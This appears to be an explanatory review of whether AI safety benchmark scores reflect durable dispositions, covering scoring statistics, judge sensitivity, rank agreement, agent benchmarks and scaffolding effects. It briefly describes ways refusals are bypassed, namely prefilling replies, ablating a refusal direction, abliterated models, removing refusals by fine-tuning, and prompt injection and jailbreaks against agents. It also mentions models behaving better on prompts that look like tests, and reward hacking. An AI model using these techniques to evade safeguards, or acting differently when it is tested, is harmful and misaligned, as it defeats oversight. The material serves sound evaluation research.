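# Do safety benchmark scores measure durable dispositions or shallow post-training?

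## What a safety score measures, and what "durable" and "shallow" mean

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring procedure that measures how safely a language model behaves. Many of the prompts ask for something the model ought to decline, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others test for social bias, flattery of the user or dishonesty. The result is usually a single number, such as a 95% refusal rate on harmful requests. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and readers tend to take them as facts about the model's character. That claim goes beyond the score, and whether it is right depends on what produced the refusals and what would change them.

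### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its training text ranges from textbooks to forum arguments, and it continues whatever text it is given in a similar style. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Given a request for a poison recipe, it may produce an answer or a rebuke, because such requests received both in the training text.

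Post-training turns this into an assistant. Developers typically start by training the model to imitate example conversations in which the assistant answers well and declines where it should. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces replies, people or other models grade them, and training adjusts the weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes) to make highly graded replies more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says this stage aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before answering, and says this reasoning helps them follow the company's safety policies.

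### How a score comes about

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) divides a benchmark into two separable parts, a prompt set and a scorer that maps each reply to a judgment. The evaluator sends the prompts to the model and collects its replies. Because the model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. The scorer then turns each reply into a number, and the evaluator averages the numbers.

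A second language model, called the judge, usually does the scoring, using written instructions, a rubric and a scale. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five benchmarks that range in size from 100 unsafe prompts to more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about social bias. A language model grades the replies in four of the five. For HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, two judges rate each reply on a five-point rubric and the suite averages their ratings.

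Judges look for different things. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that the field generally equates safety with refusal, though newer work also asks whether the reply is helpful, for example by explaining why the model can't comply. Many replies are neither a clean refusal nor a clean answer. Anthropic describes one in which the model declined to name an injection dose but gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. A scorer that looks for specific harmful detail could easily disagree about that reply with one that counts any degree of answering. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively, and its evaluation flagged many such replies even when they discouraged drug use.

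A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful prompts and be useless, so careful evaluators also report how often a model refuses harmless ones. They also have to say whether they tested the model alone or with the safeguards used in the product, such as filters and monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both run their main harmful-request tests without those safeguards, so the scores describe the model itself, and customers may see rather different behaviour.

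### A score of 95%, worked by hand

Suppose a benchmark has 200 harmful prompts, the model replies once to each, and the scorer counts 190 refusals. The refusal rate is 190/200, or 95%. With another 200 prompts of the same kind the count would probably have come out a little different, and the standard error estimates by how much. For yes/no scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n the number of prompts:

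√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 92% to 98%. If a second model refuses 186 of 200 prompts, it scores 93%. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, which is larger than the two-point gap, so this evidence doesn't show that the first model is safer. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually reduces this standard error, because models tend to fail on the same prompts.

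The calculation treats the prompts as independent draws. If the 200 prompts were 40 requests in five wordings each, and the model always treated the five alike, there would be only 40 independent observations and the standard error would rise to about 3.4 points. Asking each prompt several times helps a little because it averages out the randomness in the replies, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which prompts the benchmark happens to contain.

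Published scores have the same form. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single-turn harmful requests, plus or minus 0.73 points. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message).

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Miller's interval concerns that wider population, so it does not account for prompts of another kind, changes to the model or mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly counts four evasive answers as refusals, the score is two points too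 high. Benchmark prompts also may not resemble ordinary use. OpenAI built its current test set around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Two readings of the same number

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of HarmBench, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) divide the inference from a score to a model's behavior into three parts. The data are passes and failures on particular prompts. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The data support this claim only with a warrant, which is a reason to think that one underlying tendency produced the passes.

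On the disposition reading, the 190 refusals are a sample of a tendency that will also show up on requests nobody has tried yet. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" in much this sense, for a model's stable tendencies to act in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. On the trained-response reading, post-training taught the model to refuse prompts of roughly this kind, and the score measures how well it learned to do so. The score then gives little reason to expect the same behavior on different prompts or from a different model.

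On both readings, post-training produced the refusals. Training can produce a real disposition, so the disagreement is over how general and robust the result is. Both readings predict another score near 95% if the benchmark is run again, so telling them apart requires testing the model under different conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the related point that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

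### What each reading predicts

An evaluator could first change the prompt and leave the weights alone, by translating the 200 requests, burying them in long documents, or putting the model inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls, so a harmful request may reach the model as one routine step in a longer job. If the score reflects a durable disposition, the model should again refuse about 190 requests, within sampling error, provided it still understands what they are for. If the score reflects a shallow trained response, refusals should become less common as the prompts move away from those used in post-training. A drop in the score isn't enough to show that the response is shallow, because the judge may be worse at grading the new replies, or the model may have failed to understand the request.

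Researchers can change a model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which consists of two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. Their product is added to the original matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it holds 65,536, or one for every 256. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, without further training. The model then takes fewer computing resources to run, but the weights have rounding errors. Ablation means deleting or suppressing a chosen part of the network to see which behaviour depended on it, either by editing the weights or by intervening while the model runs.

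Changes unrelated to safety help distinguish the two readings. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on tax questions, or quantizes it to fit a cheaper machine. If refusal is a disposition as settled as the model's other abilities, it should suffer no more than they do, and a model that still does arithmetic and writes good French should still refuse. The trained-response reading predicts that refusals will fall while the other abilities hold up. On either reading, enough training aimed at removing refusal would presumably succeed, just as enough training would remove the French. The readings differ on how small a change is enough to weaken refusal, and how unrelated to safety that change can be.

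Version changes are harder to interpret. Kaplan points out that providers update models under unchanged names, so users may not know a model has changed. If the developer trained the old weights further, the disposition reading predicts that refusal carries over, while the trained-response reading predicts that the score varies with the safety data used in each round. If the developer trained a new model from scratch, a steady score may show only that the company repeated its training process and checked the result against the same tests. Comparisons also require testing both versions the same way. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones.

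A model's safety behaviour can be durable in one respect and shallow in another. A tendency to refuse might hold in forty languages but fail inside a scaffold, or survive every rewording but disappear after an hour of fine-tuning. Calling a behaviour durable therefore means little without specifying which change it survives, whether to the prompt, the weights or the model version.

### Four senses of "shallow"

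"Shallow" is worse, because writers on safety training use it for at least four things.

In one sense, safety behaviour is shallow if post-training mainly changed the odds of a reply's opening words. A model writes token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. After "I can't help with that", the likely continuation is an apology or an explanation, while "Sure, here are the steps" is likely to be followed by the steps. If post-training mainly affected those opening words, the safety behaviour depends on them. Researchers test for this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply themselves and letting the model continue.

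A behaviour can also be localized in the network, meaning it depends on a few layers, a small share of the weights, or a single direction in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text). The natural test is ablation, or suppressing one small part of the network. If the model then stops refusing but otherwise still works, the refusals depended on that part.

Another measure is how easily a behaviour can be removed. This depends on how many training examples and how much computing time it takes to lower the refusal rate, and on how much the process damages the model's other abilities. A behaviour that disappears after a short round of fine-tuning with little compute is shallow in this sense, wherever in the network it was.

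Finally, a behaviour may be narrow, appearing only in situations like those in training. A model might refuse a request typed into a chat window but carry out the same request when it comes up during a long coding task. Or it might behave better on prompts that look like safety tests than on other prompts.

A behaviour can be shallow in one of these senses and not in another. A single direction in the activations could govern refusal across every topic and language, which would make refusal both localized and broad. A model might refuse every kind of harmful request but comply when someone prefills its reply with a friendly first sentence, so its refusal would be wide in scope but depend on how the reply begins. Intensive training on one forbidden subject could produce a refusal that is very hard to remove but covers only that subject. A behaviour spread across the whole network may still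 be easy to erase, since fine-tuning can adjust the whole network too.

They also matter in different situations. Ease of removal is a pressing concern when anyone can download the weights, or when a provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Depth in the reply matters most when users can set the model's first words. Narrow scope is a concern for anyone who uses a model in a way its developer did not test. Localization is harmless in itself, but becomes a problem when it gives someone an easy way to switch the behaviour off.

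### Where the scores go

Benchmark scores affect decisions outside research. Khan and Hadfield-Menell write that developers cite them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release, and that independent auditors use them when advising on deployment. By their account, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardized protocols, and California's SB 53 puts a similar emphasis on evaluation. They object that such rules often don't fully specify what makes an evaluation valid for a given claim. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, expects good evaluation practice to inform procurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that refusal rates are used as a proxy for real-world harm, and that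 the link between the two is often assumed.

China has gone furthest in setting a numerical pass mark. Its national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. The reference test draws at least 300 questions that a service should refuse, of which the model must refuse at least 95%, and at least 300 that it should answer, of which it may refuse at most 5%. By the arithmetic above, a model whose true refusal rate was 93% would still meet the 95% requirement on 300 questions about one time in ten. The assessors also check for a fresh safety assessment after every important update, so the drafters evidently did not assume that a pass carries over to the next version. Businesses fine-tune models for customer service, legal research and medical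 triage, as Kaplan notes. The score in the system card describes the model before this fine-tuning, so many buyers have to assume that it still applies afterwards.

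## Whether safety benchmarks agree on which models are safer

Someone choosing between two models often needs to know only which one is safer, and a ranking can be right even if every score is ten points too high. If safety scores reflect a lasting property of the models, different benchmarks should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Researchers test this by evaluating the same models on a different benchmark, or on the same benchmark with a different scorer. Rank stability is the degree to which the order stays the same across these changes.

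When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in November 2024, with results for 24 models, they cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Evaluations of state-of-the-art models had used only 12 of them. Developers who reported safety results generally chose their own narrow set of tests, which made it hard to compare models from different companies.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

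Suppose benchmark X ranks four models, from safest to least safe, as A, B, C, D. Benchmark Y ranks them A, C, B, D, and benchmark Z ranks them B, A, D, C.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models make six pairs. X and Y put five of them in the same order and reverse one (B and C), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. With no ties, rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. B and C each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Tau and rho can give different values for the same two rankings, so a tau from one study shouldn't be compared directly with a rho from another.

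Kendall's W takes three or more rankings at once. Adding up each model's ranks gives 4 for A, 6 for B, 9 for C and 11 for D. With perfect agreement the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, and with no common order they would bunch around the average of 7.5. W is the sum of the squared distances from that average, divided by the largest value the sum could have:

(12.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 12.25) / 45 = 29/45 ≈ 0.64.

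W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings produce an average W of 1 divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.33 for three benchmarks and 0.25 for four.

### The same replies under different scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five benchmarks that could be expected to agree, because HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They paired every prompt set with every scorer, making 25 combinations, and ran them on 13 open models. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models, three were abliterated (altered so that they seldom refuse), and six were popular fine-tunes, including models for finance and medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded the same reply, so when two scorers disagreed about a prompt set, the model's behaviour could not be the cause.

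The benchmarks' scorers disagreed widely about the same replies. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97.4% of replies as unsafe, while StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45%, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful detail. The researchers dropped the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from their rankings because a scorer that marks nearly every reply as unsafe can't separate one model from another.

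The researchers measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompt set. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05), a result the researchers call suggestive. The gap was widest for abliterated models and domain fine-tunes and narrower for ordinary assistants. This would make sense if ordinary assistants more often refuse outright, because scorers have less room to disagree about a flat refusal than about a partial answer.

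Results also depended on how the scorers and prompt sets were built. JailbreakBench's strict scorer gave the steadiest results across prompt sets, with a mean standard deviation of 0.056. The figure was 0.142 for StrongREJECT's scorer, which also rates how specific and convincing a reply is. HarmEval's prompt set caused the most disagreement between scorers. Its prompts were selected with a toxicity classifier, which favoured nasty wording over requests with a clear-cut harmful answer.

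A strict scorer and a lenient one could still produce the same ranking, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined ranks separately. Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed among the three safest models in every condition, and two of the abliterated models never left the bottom four. Ranks varied more in the middle, where one finance model, WiroAI-Finance, ranged over nine places out of 13, and a medical model and another finance model each ranged over six. Some movement is inevitable among models with nearly equal scores, especially with only one reply per prompt, but nine places is hard to attribute to chance. This instability matters because a company adapting a model to its own business will often end up with something like these fine-tunes.

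### Twelve ways to instruct one judge

Small changes to the scorer can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied only its instructions. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench prompts once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Some asked the judge to assess a reply claim by claim and others as a whole, and some gave it an expert persona. Zhang wrote three paraphrases of each combination.

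DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions given to the judge. Across the six models, the average range was 13.4 points, and paraphrasing the instructions alone produced a range of 10.8 points. Changing the persona or the method of assessment made a difference of only two or three points on average. One of the stricter paraphrases called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a milder one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", and it's hard to see why that should matter.

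The rankings were much steadier than the rates. Mean tau between instruction sets was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Under all 12 instruction sets, DeepSeek V3 came last and MiniMax M2 came first or tied for first. In one of the larger differences, one set gave the order MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3, and another moved Sonnet down two places, behind Kimi and GLM. That reverses two of the 15 pairs and gives a tau of (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. When Zhang resampled the prompts, the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet differed between at least two instruction sets in 84% of the resamples. Sonnet also graded its own replies here, which may have affected its position.

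Most of the variation came from copyright prompts, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points depending on the judge's instructions, enough to move the overall rate by about ten points. People can reasonably disagree over whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3. The judge's wording therefore affects a score for refusing weapons requests much less than the variation in the overall rate suggests.

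In another experiment, Zhang also varied the judge model, and mean tau fell to 0.74. But GLM-5 graded all the replies for the paraphrases that had been strictest with Sonnet, so the effect of a strict judge can't be separated from the effect of strict instructions. The study also had no human labels, so it can't establish which instructions were right. Zhang concludes that benchmarks are under-specified, which is a weaker claim than saying they are inaccurate.

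### Whether "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks

In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed multitrait-multimethod analysis, a way to test whether an instrument measures the trait it is named for. Suppose researchers measure anxiety and sociability, each by questionnaire and by interview. The two measures of anxiety should correlate more strongly than the two questionnaires do. If the questionnaires correlate more strongly instead, the scores may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

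Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran a multitrait-multimethod analysis with harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For each category, they calculated how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models (the convergent correlation) and how well that category's ranking agreed with those of other categories in the same benchmark (the discriminant correlation). A category passed if its convergent correlation was higher, and four of the ten did.

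| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
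| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The size of the correlations matters more here than whether a category passes. Malware fails and physical harm passes, but both have correlations of around 0.8 in both columns. Benchmarks rank models fairly similarly on whether they help with malware, and models that refuse malware requests also tend to refuse fraud. This is what we would expect if models differed in a general tendency to refuse. However, three of the 13 models were abliterated, and models that seldom refuse anything will rank low in almost every category, which raises all the correlations.

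Benchmarks agree less on privacy, political campaigning and hate. How models rank on privacy in one benchmark poorly predicts how they rank on it in another. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so some of the mismatch may come from prompts that have the same label but little else in common. They also read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions.

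### Agents, and the danger of small panels

Safety benchmarks disagree more about agents, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent violates ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance target.

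The benchmarks showed little agreement on which models were safer. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time (p = 0.94). Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, but the injected instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against both every time.

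The W of 0.10, calculated on the 11 models with complete results, depends on how ties are handled. Ten of those models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. Recomputing W from the paper's rounded rates, with tied models sharing their average rank and the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19. This is still below 0.25, the average for four random orders, so these four benchmarks offer no evidence of a common order.

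Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended the comparison to as many as 22 models, 18 of which completed AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. R-Judge shows a model the record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe. The benchmarks again ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it labelled only 4% of them correctly. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks.

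Across 18 models, there was almost no correlation between doing less harm on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records (rho = +0.02). Early in the project, results from only seven models had suggested a trade-off, with the less harmful models worse at recognising harmless records (rho = −0.64). When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The 18-model result was also fragile, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

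This should lower confidence in most numbers of this kind, including those from the 13-model and 12-model studies above. A dozen models, several from the same companies, are enough to show that rankings differ, but not to estimate precisely how strongly two benchmarks are related.

### Whether safety scores track capability

An older suspicion is that safety benchmarks agree, where they do, because they all measure general capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues coined the term "safetywashing" for ordinary capability gains that pass for progress on safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell summarise that work as finding that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. If that were true of all safety benchmarks, a high safety score would show little beyond a model's general capability.

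Wang and colleagues' audit suggests that the answer depends on the benchmark and even on the metric. They tested the models on MMLU and GPQA, which measure academic knowledge. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at +0.71. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated with MMLU at only +0.16, down from 0.85 on the first nine models.

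R-Judge's headline metric, F1, can also reward calling every record unsafe. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model identifies). In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527/1.527). That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

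Other kinds of safety showed no consistent link to knowledge. Across 21 models, those with higher scores on the knowledge tests tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), the correlation was +0.08 across the original 21 models and +0.34 across 41. The developer seemed to matter more. After adjustment for knowledge scores, differences between companies corresponded to roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail-and-leak ranks and over half of the variation in the jailbreak ranks. Wang and colleagues don't draw a causal conclusion, and each company contributed only a few models. Still, this pattern would be expected if scores depended on how each company does its post-training, which is compatible with both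 the disposition reading and the trained-response reading.

### Perhaps they measure different things

One objection is that benchmarks with different targets have no reason to agree. Wang and colleagues say of their own results that disagreement between AgentHarm and R-Judge doesn't make either one invalid. For example, a model might reliably refuse a criminal's request and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

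The reply is right about much of the agent evidence, and it makes a low W across four such different tests mostly unsurprising. It explains less of the disagreement over privacy, where the benchmarks are at least presented as covering the same harm. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 never followed an injected instruction on InjecAgent but always did on AgentDojo, even though both test resistance to prompt injection. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as a real vulnerability because models ranked in much the same order across four of its simulated workplaces, with taus from 0.76 to 0.92. But a quirk of the setup shared by all four workplaces would produce the same consistency.

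If the benchmarks measure separate properties, "model A is safer than model B" has no clear meaning until someone names the property. Narrower claims are still possible, and the best supported one concerns compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts across 19 models, after adjusting for knowledge. The interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, but the two tests differ in format and both measure whether the model helps with something harmful. Together with the correlations of around 0.8 for fraud and physical harm, this is decent evidence that refusal scores measure something more general than responses to one benchmark's prompts.

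Item response theory is a statistical method that can estimate a single trait underlying a model's benchmark responses. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used it to give each model a "latent safety ability", θ, and each prompt a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe reply is then 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but θ still spread them out because it gives more weight to the prompts that separate models well. Reading θ as a measured disposition would be a mistake, because the researchers fitted it separately for each benchmark. They consider validation across safety benchmarks ill-posed because the benchmarks target different harms.

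Even if every benchmark ranked 50 models in the same order, that agreement wouldn't show whether the models' safety was durable or shallow. Companies might have trained the same shallow response into their models with varying thoroughness, and every benchmark would pick up the difference. The study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell includes a small example. Some of its most stable ranks belong to abliterated models, which stay near the bottom because someone altered the network to switch off most of their refusals. The scorers agree about these models because they are all detecting the loss of refusal, a behaviour that was evidently removable.

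Unstable ranks don't show that a disposition is missing, either. Two models with equally settled habits of refusal can swap ranks when chance or an overly strict judge changes a few results, and a model's rank can fall because a competitor improved. The same caution applies to Gringras's near-zero estimate of how well scores generalise across benchmarks. Comparing benchmarks can show whether a score depends on the benchmark used, but it doesn't test whether the behaviour holds up under pressure.

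### How the current public rankings work

Public rankings have multiplied in 2026, and their makers have dealt with the measurement problem in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. One is a version of FORTRESS. According to Scale Labs, FORTRESS pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and uses a panel of language models to grade replies against a rubric written for that prompt. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones and gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. That seems wise given how poorly benchmarks agree about privacy, but it makes the index narrower than its name suggests.

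Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, reports separate results for each of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its misuse benchmarks give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The three models rank in the same order for biological weapons and for reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. This agreement is encouraging, but two of the three are closely related models from OpenAI.

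FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates what an attacker using the nonprofit's toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 to break Grok 4.5 across every domain and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. Ranking models by this cost may give a different order from ranking them by attackers' success rate per attempt. An attacker may need only one success, and if attempts were independent, a model that fails on 1.4% of them would have about a three in four chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts.

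By contrast, AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests into one score from 0 to 100. The six include tests of resistance to jailbreaks, willingness to lie under pressure and overconfidence on difficult academic questions. If these tests are as weakly related as the agent benchmarks, the ranking of models depends heavily on which six the makers chose and how they weighted them.

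Several of these rankings also measure safeguards outside the model. FAR.AI includes filters and monitors among the safeguards it attacks. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. These tests give a fair picture of what a determined attacker would face, but they are a poor way to compare two models' dispositions because a filter may account for part of one model's score.

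Readers can't tell from the headline figures whether Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's rankings agree, because the figures have no model in common. FAR.AI announced results for four models in July, and the newest reports on Gray Swan's front page cover releases from November. Neither Gray Swan's front page nor FAR.AI's announcement gives error ranges for the scores, though FAR.AI does give a lower bound for the two models it couldn't break.

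## How wording, answer format and signs of a test change the score

Researchers can test whether a safety score reflects a durable disposition without changing the model's weights. They can reword a question, remove its answer options, run the model in a scaffold or hide signs that it is being tested. These changes often shift the score, but it is hard to tell whether the model's behaviour changed or only the way it was measured.

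### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The version dated October 1, 2026 covers 60,112 scored replies from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, which is rare in this field.

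The models were tested on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, using opinion questions from users who have made their views clear. The fourth has 125 harmful requests and 375 harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench. A model scores well on it by refusing the harmful requests and answering the rest.

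In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the rest, and a final call, the reducer, combines their answers.

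Across all benchmarks, the models gave safe answers to 75.9% of the questions when asked directly. The rate was 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. The map-reduce drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two drops, of 0.8 points each, are within the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance for differences too small to matter.

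Those two small losses are less reassuring than they look. The ReAct scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool. In about three quarters of the records it never did, so those runs were one ordinary call with extra instructions. The critic's average hides larger changes in opposite directions, with BBQ scores falling by about 7.5 points and TruthfulQA scores rising by about four.

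### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. A BBQ question might offer "Robert", "Not answerable" and "Margaret", and "Not answerable" is correct if the passage doesn't give the answer. When the models split these questions, they rarely copied the options into the sub-questions. Gringras inspected 150 map-reduce runs and found markers of answer options in 75 of the prompts sent to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached the workers. The workers therefore answered open questions, while the reducer saw the options and had to pick one based on the workers' answers.

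To test whether the missing answer options caused the drop, Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions per model with the options pasted into every worker's prompt. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 in map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost, or 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The missing options probably explain much of the loss on these two benchmarks, but the new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped separately. Longer reasoning is a poor explanation for the loss, because scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked five models to reason at length with the question left whole.

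The loss is real for a company that runs a model in such a pipeline, because its users get worse answers whatever the cause. But it does not show that the model is less inclined to avoid bias when it works in a scaffold, because for much of the run the model had not been given the question that the benchmark scores.

### Multiple choice against open answers

Gringras then tested format on its own by giving five of the models 220 questions, both with and without answer options. Half the runs used a direct call, and half used three workers that each saw the whole question.

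| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI systems | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
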